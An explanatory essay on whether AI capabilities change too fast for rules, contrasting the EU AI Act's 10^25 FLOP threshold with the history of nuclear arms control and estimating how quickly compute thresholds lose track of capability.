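# Governing AI capabilities that change faster than rules can be revised

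## The argument and the terms it needs

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and company practices through which people try to control what artificial intelligence systems do and who can use them. Since 2023 much of it has concerned frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. One of the main laws in the field is the European Union's AI Act. In December 2023 the EU's negotiators agreed that the law would presume a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk if a company used more than 10^25 FLOP, a unit of computation, to train it. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, and companies whose models carry it have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.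 The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine companies over these duties in August 2026, 32 months after the negotiators agreed on the threshold, and AI companies replaced their leading models several times in between.

Many writers on AI governance see delays like this as a reason governments cannot control AI the way they came to control nuclear weapons. To follow their argument, readers need to know what the EU's number counts.

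### Training compute and FLOP

Inside a computer, a language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that really follows, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. It repeats this over trillions of words. Each repetition consists of additions and multiplications on numbers in floating-point format, which is the computer's version of scientific notation. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them that go into training a model. (FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. The EU's line is a total.)

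For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate. When the model processes one token, meaning a word or a fragment of a word, each parameter takes part in about two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A company that trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 380 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously at full speed, would take two weeks.

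A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Regulators would rather know how capable a model is, but nobody knows that until the model has been trained and tested. The company can estimate compute beforehand because it chooses the number of parameters and training tokens. For most of the last decade, more compute also went together with more ability. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the AI company Inflection, says the compute used for the most powerful models had grown tenfold each year over the previous ten years. It adds that unexpected abilities had emerged with each new order of magnitude.

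Compute also attracts regulators because it depends on physical things. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is her main source on this point, reasoned that a government can control chips in a way it cannot control data or algorithms, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also listed ways chips differ from fissile material. Chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect. A company can also release the parameters of a finished model, which lets other people use it without repeating the training, and uranium has no equivalent.

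### The argument in five steps

Many essays and papers contrast nuclear weapons with AI, but each usually gives only part of the argument. The full argument has five steps.

1. What governments had to control in nuclear weapons changed slowly enough for definitions and lessons to last. An inspector who learned which materials go into a bomb could use that knowledge for a whole career.
2. AI capabilities and costs change within months.
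3. Rules take years to write and are slow to revise.
4. A rule tied to a technical measure fails once that measure no longer tracks capability. If companies learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a line at 10^25 FLOP will miss models that its authors meant to catch.
5. So the nuclear path, from crisis to lasting rules, is not open for AI.

The nuclear path in step 5 runs from the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities in 1945, which shocked governments into looking for controls, to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which is still in force. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, estimated that governments needed about 25 years to negotiate and implement the treaty.

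The first three steps are claims about speed, which readers can check against dates and measurements. Step 4 concerns only rules that contain a technical measure, but the conclusion in step 5 covers lasting rules of any sort. That conclusion requires two more assumptions. The first is that lasting rules for AI would need a technical measure at their core, as the nuclear rules did. The second is that lessons from an accident with one generation of AI systems would not carry over to the next. Writers who make the contrast seldom state either assumption.

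### Who makes the contrast

The best-known version of the argument is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by former US secretary of state Henry A. Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison. They named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count. And AI is advancing "at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations impossible", whereas arms control "developed over decades". This third difference corresponds to steps 2 and 3, the fast technology and the slow rules. Their explanation of why nuclear control worked differs a little from step 1, because they stressed that the weapons could be counted and said less about whether the weapons stayed the same.

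Kissinger and Allison did not draw the conclusion in step 5. They called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, but still held that the lessons of the nuclear era, properly adapted, were the best guidance leaders had. Their recommendations followed the nuclear model fairly closely: a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, talks between the two countries' scientists, and eventually an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. In their view, the speed of AI changed the timetable. Governments had to act before AI became part of each country's security structure, and had to expect to revise their decisions repeatedly as they learned more.

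Bremmer and Suleyman, writing in the same year, came much closer to the full argument. They wrote that AI moves "far too quickly for policymakers to respond at their usual pace". As evidence of that pace, they cited the EU's earlier digital laws on data protection and online platforms, which by their count had taken a decade or more to materialize. They noted that the AI Act was then due to apply in full only from 2026, and predicted that models would by then have "advanced beyond recognition". On costs, they reported that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. This also bears on step 4, because a smaller model of equal ability may need much less compute.

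Mustafa Suleyman and Ian Bremmer argued that the nuclear comparison "looks ever more out of date", partly because AI changes so quickly. AI systems are also easier to copy and steal than bombs, and private companies control them. Even a government that keeps advanced chips from a rival can do little about a model that someone has already trained, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suleyman and Bremmer concluded that nobody can ever fully specify AI governance, and that the rules must be "agile" enough to change with the technology. They rejected the nuclear template but remained quite hopeful about international institutions, and they preferred to model AI governance on the bodies that watch over global financial stability.

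The comparison between AI and nuclear technology remains common. Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI, then argued against the comparison. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Gibbons called the comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the media. She also cited two experts who saw no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a powerful capability that its users can keep improving.

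Several statements from 2026 repeat the point about speed in nearly the same terms. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, wrote that frontier AI laboratories can alter global security "faster than states and international organizations can design regulations". All three work on nuclear arms control and nonproliferation, and as their title suggests, they wanted arms control that looks ahead, which puts them nearer to Kissinger and Allison than to step 5. Minval Politika's 2026 Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay similarly says that companies are developing AI faster than states can regulate it. The essay then turns to the crisis at the start of the nuclear path, noting that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. It argues that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

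Andreas Kluth based his version of the argument on game theory in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column. Rivals who face each other repeatedly can settle into a stable arrangement, and he thought the United States and the Soviet Union had done so through deterrence. He saw nothing stable in AI, which had leapt ahead within a few months. A commentary in UN Today combined steps 2 and 3, saying that AI development cycles "compress what once took decades into months" and that the regulatory frameworks governments build now will need rebuilding within years.

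Hatz found that the 43 works she reviewed consistently raise several differences between AI and nuclear technology, including the unprecedented speed of AI progress, the intangibility of AI software, the dominance of private firms, the difficulty of verification and the lack of agreement about the risks. One of the works, by Hausenloy and Dennis, claims specifically that AI develops faster than institutions respond. A reader who doubts the five steps could still reject the nuclear model because of the other differences. Hatz defended the comparison. She argued that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and that historical proposals for radical control widen the range of options policymakers will consider.

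### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars already had a name for steps 2 and 3: the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant described it in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg applied the idea to the AI Act about ten days after negotiators had finished. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI. It dealt with systems designed for a specific purpose, such as assessing the risk that a person will reoffend. ChatGPT appeared before the proposal had become law, and negotiators spent the final weeks of the talks fighting over models that the proposal had not anticipated.

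Emborg also cited how long three products took to reach 100 million users: four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half for Instagram, and two months for ChatGPT. These figures measure adoption, so they show how little time a regulator has before a product is widely used, but not how fast the underlying capability improves, which is the claim in step 2.

Governments can close the gap between AI and its oversight by speeding up oversight or by slowing the development and release of the technology. Emborg concentrated on faster oversight, which she considered less controversial and more clearly within the power of EU legislators, but she thought it a mistake to dismiss the other option.

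The standard reason for doubting that starting earlier would solve the problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, people can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Later they understand the effects, but by then the technology is so embedded that changing course is very expensive. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) describes the late stage for AI, in which developers have moved through several generations of models by the time anyone formally identifies a failure, and the weakness is in systems that society relies on.

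The AI Act went through both halves of the dilemma in under three years. In 2021 the Commission could have regulated general-purpose models fairly freely, but did not see the need. By late 2023 the need was clear, but by then companies had products to protect and were lobbying to keep their models out of the Act.

The Collingridge dilemma would arise even with a technology that took fifty years to mature, but a fast technology makes it worse by shortening the period in which people know enough to act and can still act easily. The pacing problem is a reason to hurry, while the Collingridge dilemma implies that people who hurry will write rules for a technology they do not yet understand. A compute threshold is one way to act early despite that ignorance, because legislators can decide how much computation should trigger scrutiny without knowing what future models will do. They then depend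 on that threshold continuing to identify the models that worry them.

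## What stayed fixed in nuclear weapons and what changed

Governments trying to control nuclear weapons could measure something more dependable than training compute. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and designers have found no way around this in eighty years. Step 1 of the argument, that the things governments had to control changed slowly, rests mainly on this fact. The claim is right about the materials but a poor description of the weapons, which changed enormously in their first three decades. It also leaves out how much easier it became to hide the work.

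### Critical mass and the list of materials

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Few kinds of atom can sustain this reaction, and the two that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass, the smallest amount in which the reaction sustains itself, is roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235 or 10 kilograms of plutonium-239 for a bare metal sphere.

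Designers can get by with less. A shell that reflects neutrons back into the metal lowers the critical mass, and so does compressing the metal with explosives: at twice the density, a quarter of the mass is enough. The Hiroshima bomb did not use compression, and by the reckoning of Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it contained about 64 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Cochran also gave estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. They put the uranium needed for a slightly larger explosion, 20 kilotons, at 16 kilograms for a country with basic skills and 5 kilograms for one with advanced skills. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

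Bomb designers reduced the fissile material a weapon needs by a factor of up to thirteen, just as AI developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Much of that reduction came at once, since the Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days after Hiroshima, already used compression and needed only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Physics sets a minimum of a few kilograms, whereas nobody has found a comparable minimum for training compute.

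This let the founders of the IAEA list the materials by name in the agency's 1956 Statute. The list, which still appears in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, is plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. (Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that countries are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons.) The founders also allowed the agency's Board of Governors to add other materials. In 1999 the Board considered neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactor fuel. It judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and saw practically none from americium at that time. It arranged to monitor both but did not change the definition. U.S. law uses the same definition, as *Title 22, §6324* of the U.S. Code takes its meaning of "special fissionable material"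 from the 1956 Statute.

### The 20% line

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5%. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, such fuel makes a poor bomb because the lower the share, the more uranium a chain reaction needs, until the device is too big to deliver. Weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90%, but the IAEA classes uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched and treats it as material that a country could put into a weapon without enriching it further.

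The number looks like a fact of physics, but it began as a compromise over reactor exports. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had offered in December 1953 to share civil nuclear technology with other countries, and Hafstad had to work out what kind of uranium the United States could safely send them, and how much. He noted that nobody had officially decided what counted as weapon quality. Below about 5%, he wrote, no amount of uranium would explode. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, considered 10% unsuitable for any practical weapon. For richer uranium he offered a formula for the smallest total mass that could produce a one-kiloton explosion:

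mass in kilograms = 2 / C^1.7

Here C is the share of uranium-235. At 93% the formula gives about 2.3 kilograms, and at 20% about 31.

Hafstad recommended treating uranium enriched up to 10% as harmless in any amount, and uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% as harmless only if no country held more than the formula allowed. He thought a bomb made from 20% enriched uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity", and he favored a 20% ceiling because reactors could run on uranium at that level without losing much performance.

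The mass limit did not last. One common type of American research reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms of 20% uranium, nearly a country's whole allowance, before any refuelling. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20% ceiling and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. By 1978 it had exported almost 18 tons for research reactors. That year it started a programme to return those reactors to low-enriched fuel, but it did not revive the mass limit. The United States twice changed how much risk it would accept for the sake of its reactor exports, although the physics of uranium stayed the same.

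The case for keeping research reactor fuel just under 20% uranium-235 involves a trade-off. Fuel with less uranium-235 is harder to turn into a bomb when fresh, but it produces more plutonium as the reactor burns it. *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) covers both effects in its review of the reasons for choosing that level.

New reactor designs have reopened the question. Many proposed small reactors would run on uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, a range that Hafstad had considered safe only in limited amounts. The industry calls this fuel HALEU, for high-assay low-enriched uranium. In June 2024 five scientists argued in the journal *Science* that a country could use HALEU directly in weapons, a finding that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) contrasted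 with "a widely held assumption". The American Nuclear Society's *Open letter to Science* disputed their article. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) noted that both sides wanted it to evaluate the risk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the agency was finalizing plans to commission a study from the National Academies.

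### The significant quantity

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should alarm them. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The IAEA warns against confusing these figures with critical masses, because they allow for the material a country would lose while making the bomb.

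An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the values in 1977, and Cochran stressed that the group called them provisional guidelines. The US government had circulated the figures of 8 and 25 kilograms in a diplomatic cable that October. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, told the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the criteria in the cable were not based on any formal study or analysis. The cable's drafters preferred to start the "high" category at 10% enrichment but were ready to accept 20%. The commission's staff saw no reason to depart from 20%, and they worried that publishing such quantities might suggest that smaller thefts did not matter.

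These provisional numbers have lasted almost half a century. They appeared in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, confirmed that they still apply. NRDC argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Cochran also found that, oddly, a country could further enrich one significant quantity of 20% uranium and end up with three significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium.

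Moore explained that the IAEA leaves the numbers alone because the significant quantity determines how often inspectors must visit. Cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is chronically short of money, so any change would start a political fight among its member states. The significant quantity has lasted partly because bomb physics is stable and partly because correcting it would be expensive, and its survival alone doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

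### Bigger bombs and shorter warnings

Nuclear weapons changed even though the materials used to make them stayed the same. The first had yields of 15 to 20 kilotons. By 1952, according to Brown and Glaser, fission-only weapons had reached 500 kilotons. In November of that year the United States tested its first thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen. Its yield was about 10.4 megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have carried it, but within a few years both superpowers had thermonuclear bombs that aircraft could carry.

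Delivery changed almost as quickly. A bomber needed many hours to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. An intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1957, takes about half an hour. Leaders who might once have had most of a day to check a report of an attack now had minutes.

None of this required changing the list of materials, because a thermonuclear weapon still needs a fission explosion to set it off. Inspectors use the list to judge whether a country could have a bomb at all, and the size of the bomb does not matter for that question. The superpowers already had bombs, so governments that wanted to limit their arsenals had to measure something else.

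### SALT I and multiple warheads

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. Launchers were easy to count because satellites could photograph them. As long as each missile carried one warhead, the number of launchers was also a fair guide to how many targets a country could destroy.

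By 1972 this was no longer true. American engineers had developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile deliver warheads to several targets. The United States began deploying land-based missiles with three warheads each in 1970, and submarine missiles with about ten in 1971. It kept 1,054 land-based launchers throughout the decade, while the number of warheads in its strategic arsenal roughly doubled. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and then put them on larger missiles.

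People saw the problem in time. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) cites newspaper reports that a Senate panel asked for a halt to MIRV tests in March 1970. But the United States had a lead it did not want to give up, and satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Henry Kissinger, who had conducted the talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty limiting their total warheads until START I in 1991, 19 years after SALT I.

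So step 4 of the argument, in which a rule fails because its technical measure no longer tracks capability, had already happened with nuclear weapons, and with SALT I it happened before the leaders signed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which came out of the same talks, did much better. It restricted a whole kind of activity and stayed in force until the United States made a political choice to withdraw in 2002.

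### Centrifuges, Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Enrichment became easier to hide. The early method, gaseous diffusion, pushed uranium gas through membranes in vast buildings that used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuge plants instead spin the gas in rows of tall cylinders. Cochran quoted a calculation by Marvin Miller, a safeguards expert, for a centrifuge plant that could make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, roughly a significant quantity. It would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court. It would also leak very little gas for anyone to detect.

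Centrifuges shortened the time available to inspectors too. A diffusion plant that switched from making reactor fuel to making weapon-grade uranium would need months to reach full production, while a centrifuge plant needs hours. In response, six countries worked out a common way to inspect centrifuge plants in the early 1980s, and since 1995 inspectors have collected stray particles from surfaces inside the plants to see whether anyone has made highly enriched uranium there. Neither measure helps much if the IAEA does not know where a plant is.

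Iraq showed how serious that gap was. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a large secret weapons programme, parts of it at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but its biggest enrichment effort used electromagnetic separators, a method American scientists had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Changing technology therefore explains only part of the failure. Inspectors had also concentrated on material governments declared, and Iraq did not declare its secret work.

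The IAEA already had a legal right to check all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, but lacked good means of doing so. In 1993 it began a reform, Programme 93+2, that separated measures it could take under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority from member states. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must tell the IAEA about much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and exports of specialized equipment, and give inspectors wider access. The IAEA describes the purpose as checking that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct.

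The reform took six years from the discovery in Iraq, left the definitions of the materials unchanged, and is optional for states. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But according to a 2023 report on the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, 45 countries had comprehensive safeguards and no Additional Protocol in force. In those countries the IAEA could vouch only for the material that governments had declared, as in Iraq before 1991.

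### What governments learned between 1945 and 1972

For nuclear weapons, the path from crisis to lasting rules described in Step 5 was long and indirect. In August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing, Stalin signed a decree setting up a special committee on the bomb. That November, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. Negotiations at the United Nations on international control began in 1946 but failed, and according to the historian Holloway, national governments rather than international organizations went on to determine the future of atomic energy.

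Eisenhower's offer of civil nuclear technology led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Nye said the United States hoped that its exports would give it some leverage over what the receiving countries did with them. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had objected in 1954 that spreading power reactors would also spread the material for bombs, but his government still joined the agency.

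Most of the agreements now associated with nuclear control followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive while both sides prepared for war. The two governments set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and SALT I followed in 1972. In *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, Miller described the nuclear order as the gradual product of crises and near misses. In Miller and Arbatov's *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, he labelled the years from 1945 to 1970 "unmanaged competition". The nuclear field therefore also had a pacing problem, which lasted about 25 years.

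Nye asked what the superpowers had learned by the 1980s. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same goals, from complex learning, in which it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities. He examined five parts of their relationship (destructive power, control problems, proliferation, arms-race stability and the structure of deterrent forces) and found that they had learned more in some than in others.

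The evidence is uneven across subjects. After 1962, the American and Soviet governments saw that a war could start by mistake, and they set up the hotline. Their interests in limiting proliferation were close enough that Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 praised the international regime as "an effective instrument of peace". On the destructive power of nuclear weapons, Nye quoted two Soviet officers who disagreed in 1965. General Talenskii thought it a dangerous illusion that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

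In arms-race stability, the area that includes MIRVs, the warnings of 1970 changed nothing in the 1972 treaty. In force structure, Nye's notes include a case of simple learning, in which the US Air Force watched the Soviet Union keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons and decided that doing the same might be safe enough. That made American missiles more practical but did not make an agreement more likely.

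On this record, governments learned most where they feared the same accident, and least where a new weapon promised one side an advantage. The lessons about accidents also stayed useful as weapons changed. A hotline is as useful when missiles carry ten warheads as when they carry one, and nobody has to measure a weapon's power to enforce a ban on atmospheric tests. Some of the most durable nuclear rules were therefore not based on a technical measure, which contradicts an assumption that step 5 needs.

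### How each rule fared

| What the rule depended on | Did it hold still? | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which materials can sustain an explosion (IAEA Statute, 1956) | Yes | The definition still applies |
| The enrichment at which a bomb becomes practical (20% line, 1954) | Yes, but proposed reactors would use fuel close to the line | The United States dropped it for exports in 1958 and began returning to it in 1978; the IAEA still uses it, and scientists dispute it |
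| The amount of material in one bomb (significant quantity, 1977) | Nearly; better designs need less, but there is a floor | The figures have not changed, and critics think them too high |
| Where a country can enrich uranium (inspection of declared sites) | No | It failed in Iraq; the IAEA revised it in 1997, and some countries have not accepted the revision |
| How much damage one launcher can do (SALT I, 1972) | No | Both sides froze launchers and added warheads; START I limited warheads in 1991 |

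Step 1 is true of the materials but false of almost everything that countries built with them or used to make them. Stable physics did not settle the numbers, since officials chose 20% and 8 kilograms with thin analysis and with trade and budgets in the background. But because the physics was stable, a poorly chosen number stayed about as good or as bad as it had been when they chose it. Changing technology could make SALT I's launcher count a worse limit over time, and it can do the same to a compute threshold.

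## How a training-compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold goes out of date mainly because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Matching a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the EU's negotiators chose that number takes far fewer operations today. The faster the compute needed for a given ability falls, the sooner the threshold goes out of date. People who argue that AI moves too fast for law often confuse this rate with how quickly the best models improve or how quickly other developers catch up.

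### Progress at the frontier

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. It measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

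These figures are less certain than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level its strongest tested model had already reached. That month the UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. Over a year, doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17, while doubling every 4.2 months multiplies it by about 7.

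Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its data up to September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so on this measure progress sped up once and has been steady since. Nobody can convert index points into a doubling time, but both measures support step 2 of the argument for the best models, which do change substantially within months.

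Neither measure shows how much compute the improvement took. A threshold would still work fairly well when capabilities advance quickly if each new ability required more compute than the last and that requirement never fell.

### The cost of an ability that is no longer new

When researchers find better model designs, cleaner data or less wasteful training methods, algorithmic efficiency improves, and developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

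The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year, a figure that includes the effect of cheaper chips. The price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, a rate quoted by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves a reduction of about threefold a year from better algorithms, a little above the older estimate.

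Nobody knows the rate precisely. Measuring it at the frontier would require training many full-size models, which Erben and colleagues called prohibitively expensive. They added that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Developers also have little reason to publish valuable discoveries. Threefold is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but a reader who suspects that the leading companies are well ahead of published research could try sixfold.

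Prices to customers are a poorer guide. AI companies usually charge by the token, and the price of a token can fall while the price of getting a task done rises, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord noted that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most computation per answer. *Position* (Goemans and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, reported that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times more tokens. A buyer who compared only the price per token would misjudge what those results cost.

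The time other developers take to catch up is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, compares GPT-4 with an open model that the Canadian company Cohere released about a year later. Cohere's model outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. The ratio is approximate because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and parameters are only one of the two factors in training compute. Still, a year is a short head start. Once an open model has an ability, the compute needed to reproduce that ability also matters less, because a newcomer can download the model.

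### Working out the decay

Suppose that a developer needs T FLOP to reach some ability, and that algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold every year. After t years the developer needs:

compute needed = T / g^t

For the EU's line T is 10^25, and the 32 months from December 2023 to August 2026 make t about 2.67 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Compute needed by August 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
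|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | about 9 × 10^23 | 30 months |
| 3 | about 5 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 | about 8 × 10^22 | 15 months |

If g is 3, a company could match a model that was exactly at the threshold at the end of 2023 using about one-nineteenth of the compute. The cost falls further because chips have also become cheaper. Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a training cost of about $7 million. Dividing that by 19 for better algorithms and by 2.2 for cheaper chips gives about $170,000, which a university department could afford, though it covers only the computation in the final training run and not staff or failed experiments.

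By the same arithmetic, a training run just under the 10^25 FLOP line in August 2026 would produce about as much ability as a run of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced in December 2023. The largest models of that period were trained with less compute. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP as late as July 2024. So a model that the EU's presumption does not cover today could be more capable than any model the negotiators had seen.

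The formula is reliable only to the extent that progress is smooth, good methods spread, and a gain on one test carries over to others. A developer who has not learned those methods still needs the old amount of compute. Heim and Koessler warned that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use when they calculate efficiency. A company might need a nineteenth of the compute to match an earlier model at predicting text, but a larger or smaller fraction to match it at writing working computer viruses.

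If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), it falls by a factor of 13 every 28 months. That equals the entire reduction bomb designers achieved in the fissile material a bomb needs.

The threshold still goes out of date more slowly than the phrase "within months" suggests. If g is 3, a legislature that revised the threshold every two years could keep it within a factor of ten of where it started. That is a crude standard, but the IAEA has used a significant quantity that some critics think is eight times too high. Regulators could probably keep up if they agreed on whether to raise or lower the threshold.

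### The largest runs move the other way

Erben and colleagues observed that when algorithms became more efficient, companies tended to train larger models rather than spend less on compute. Between 2018 and 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows 40 to 73 times in 32 months, so a company that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would use 4 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP by August 2026.

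It is uncertain whether growth continued at that rate. Ord thought that growth in pre-training, the long initial run on general text, had already slowed. He cited reports from inside leading laboratories that much larger runs had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training text was running short. He could not tell whether growth had stopped or only slowed.

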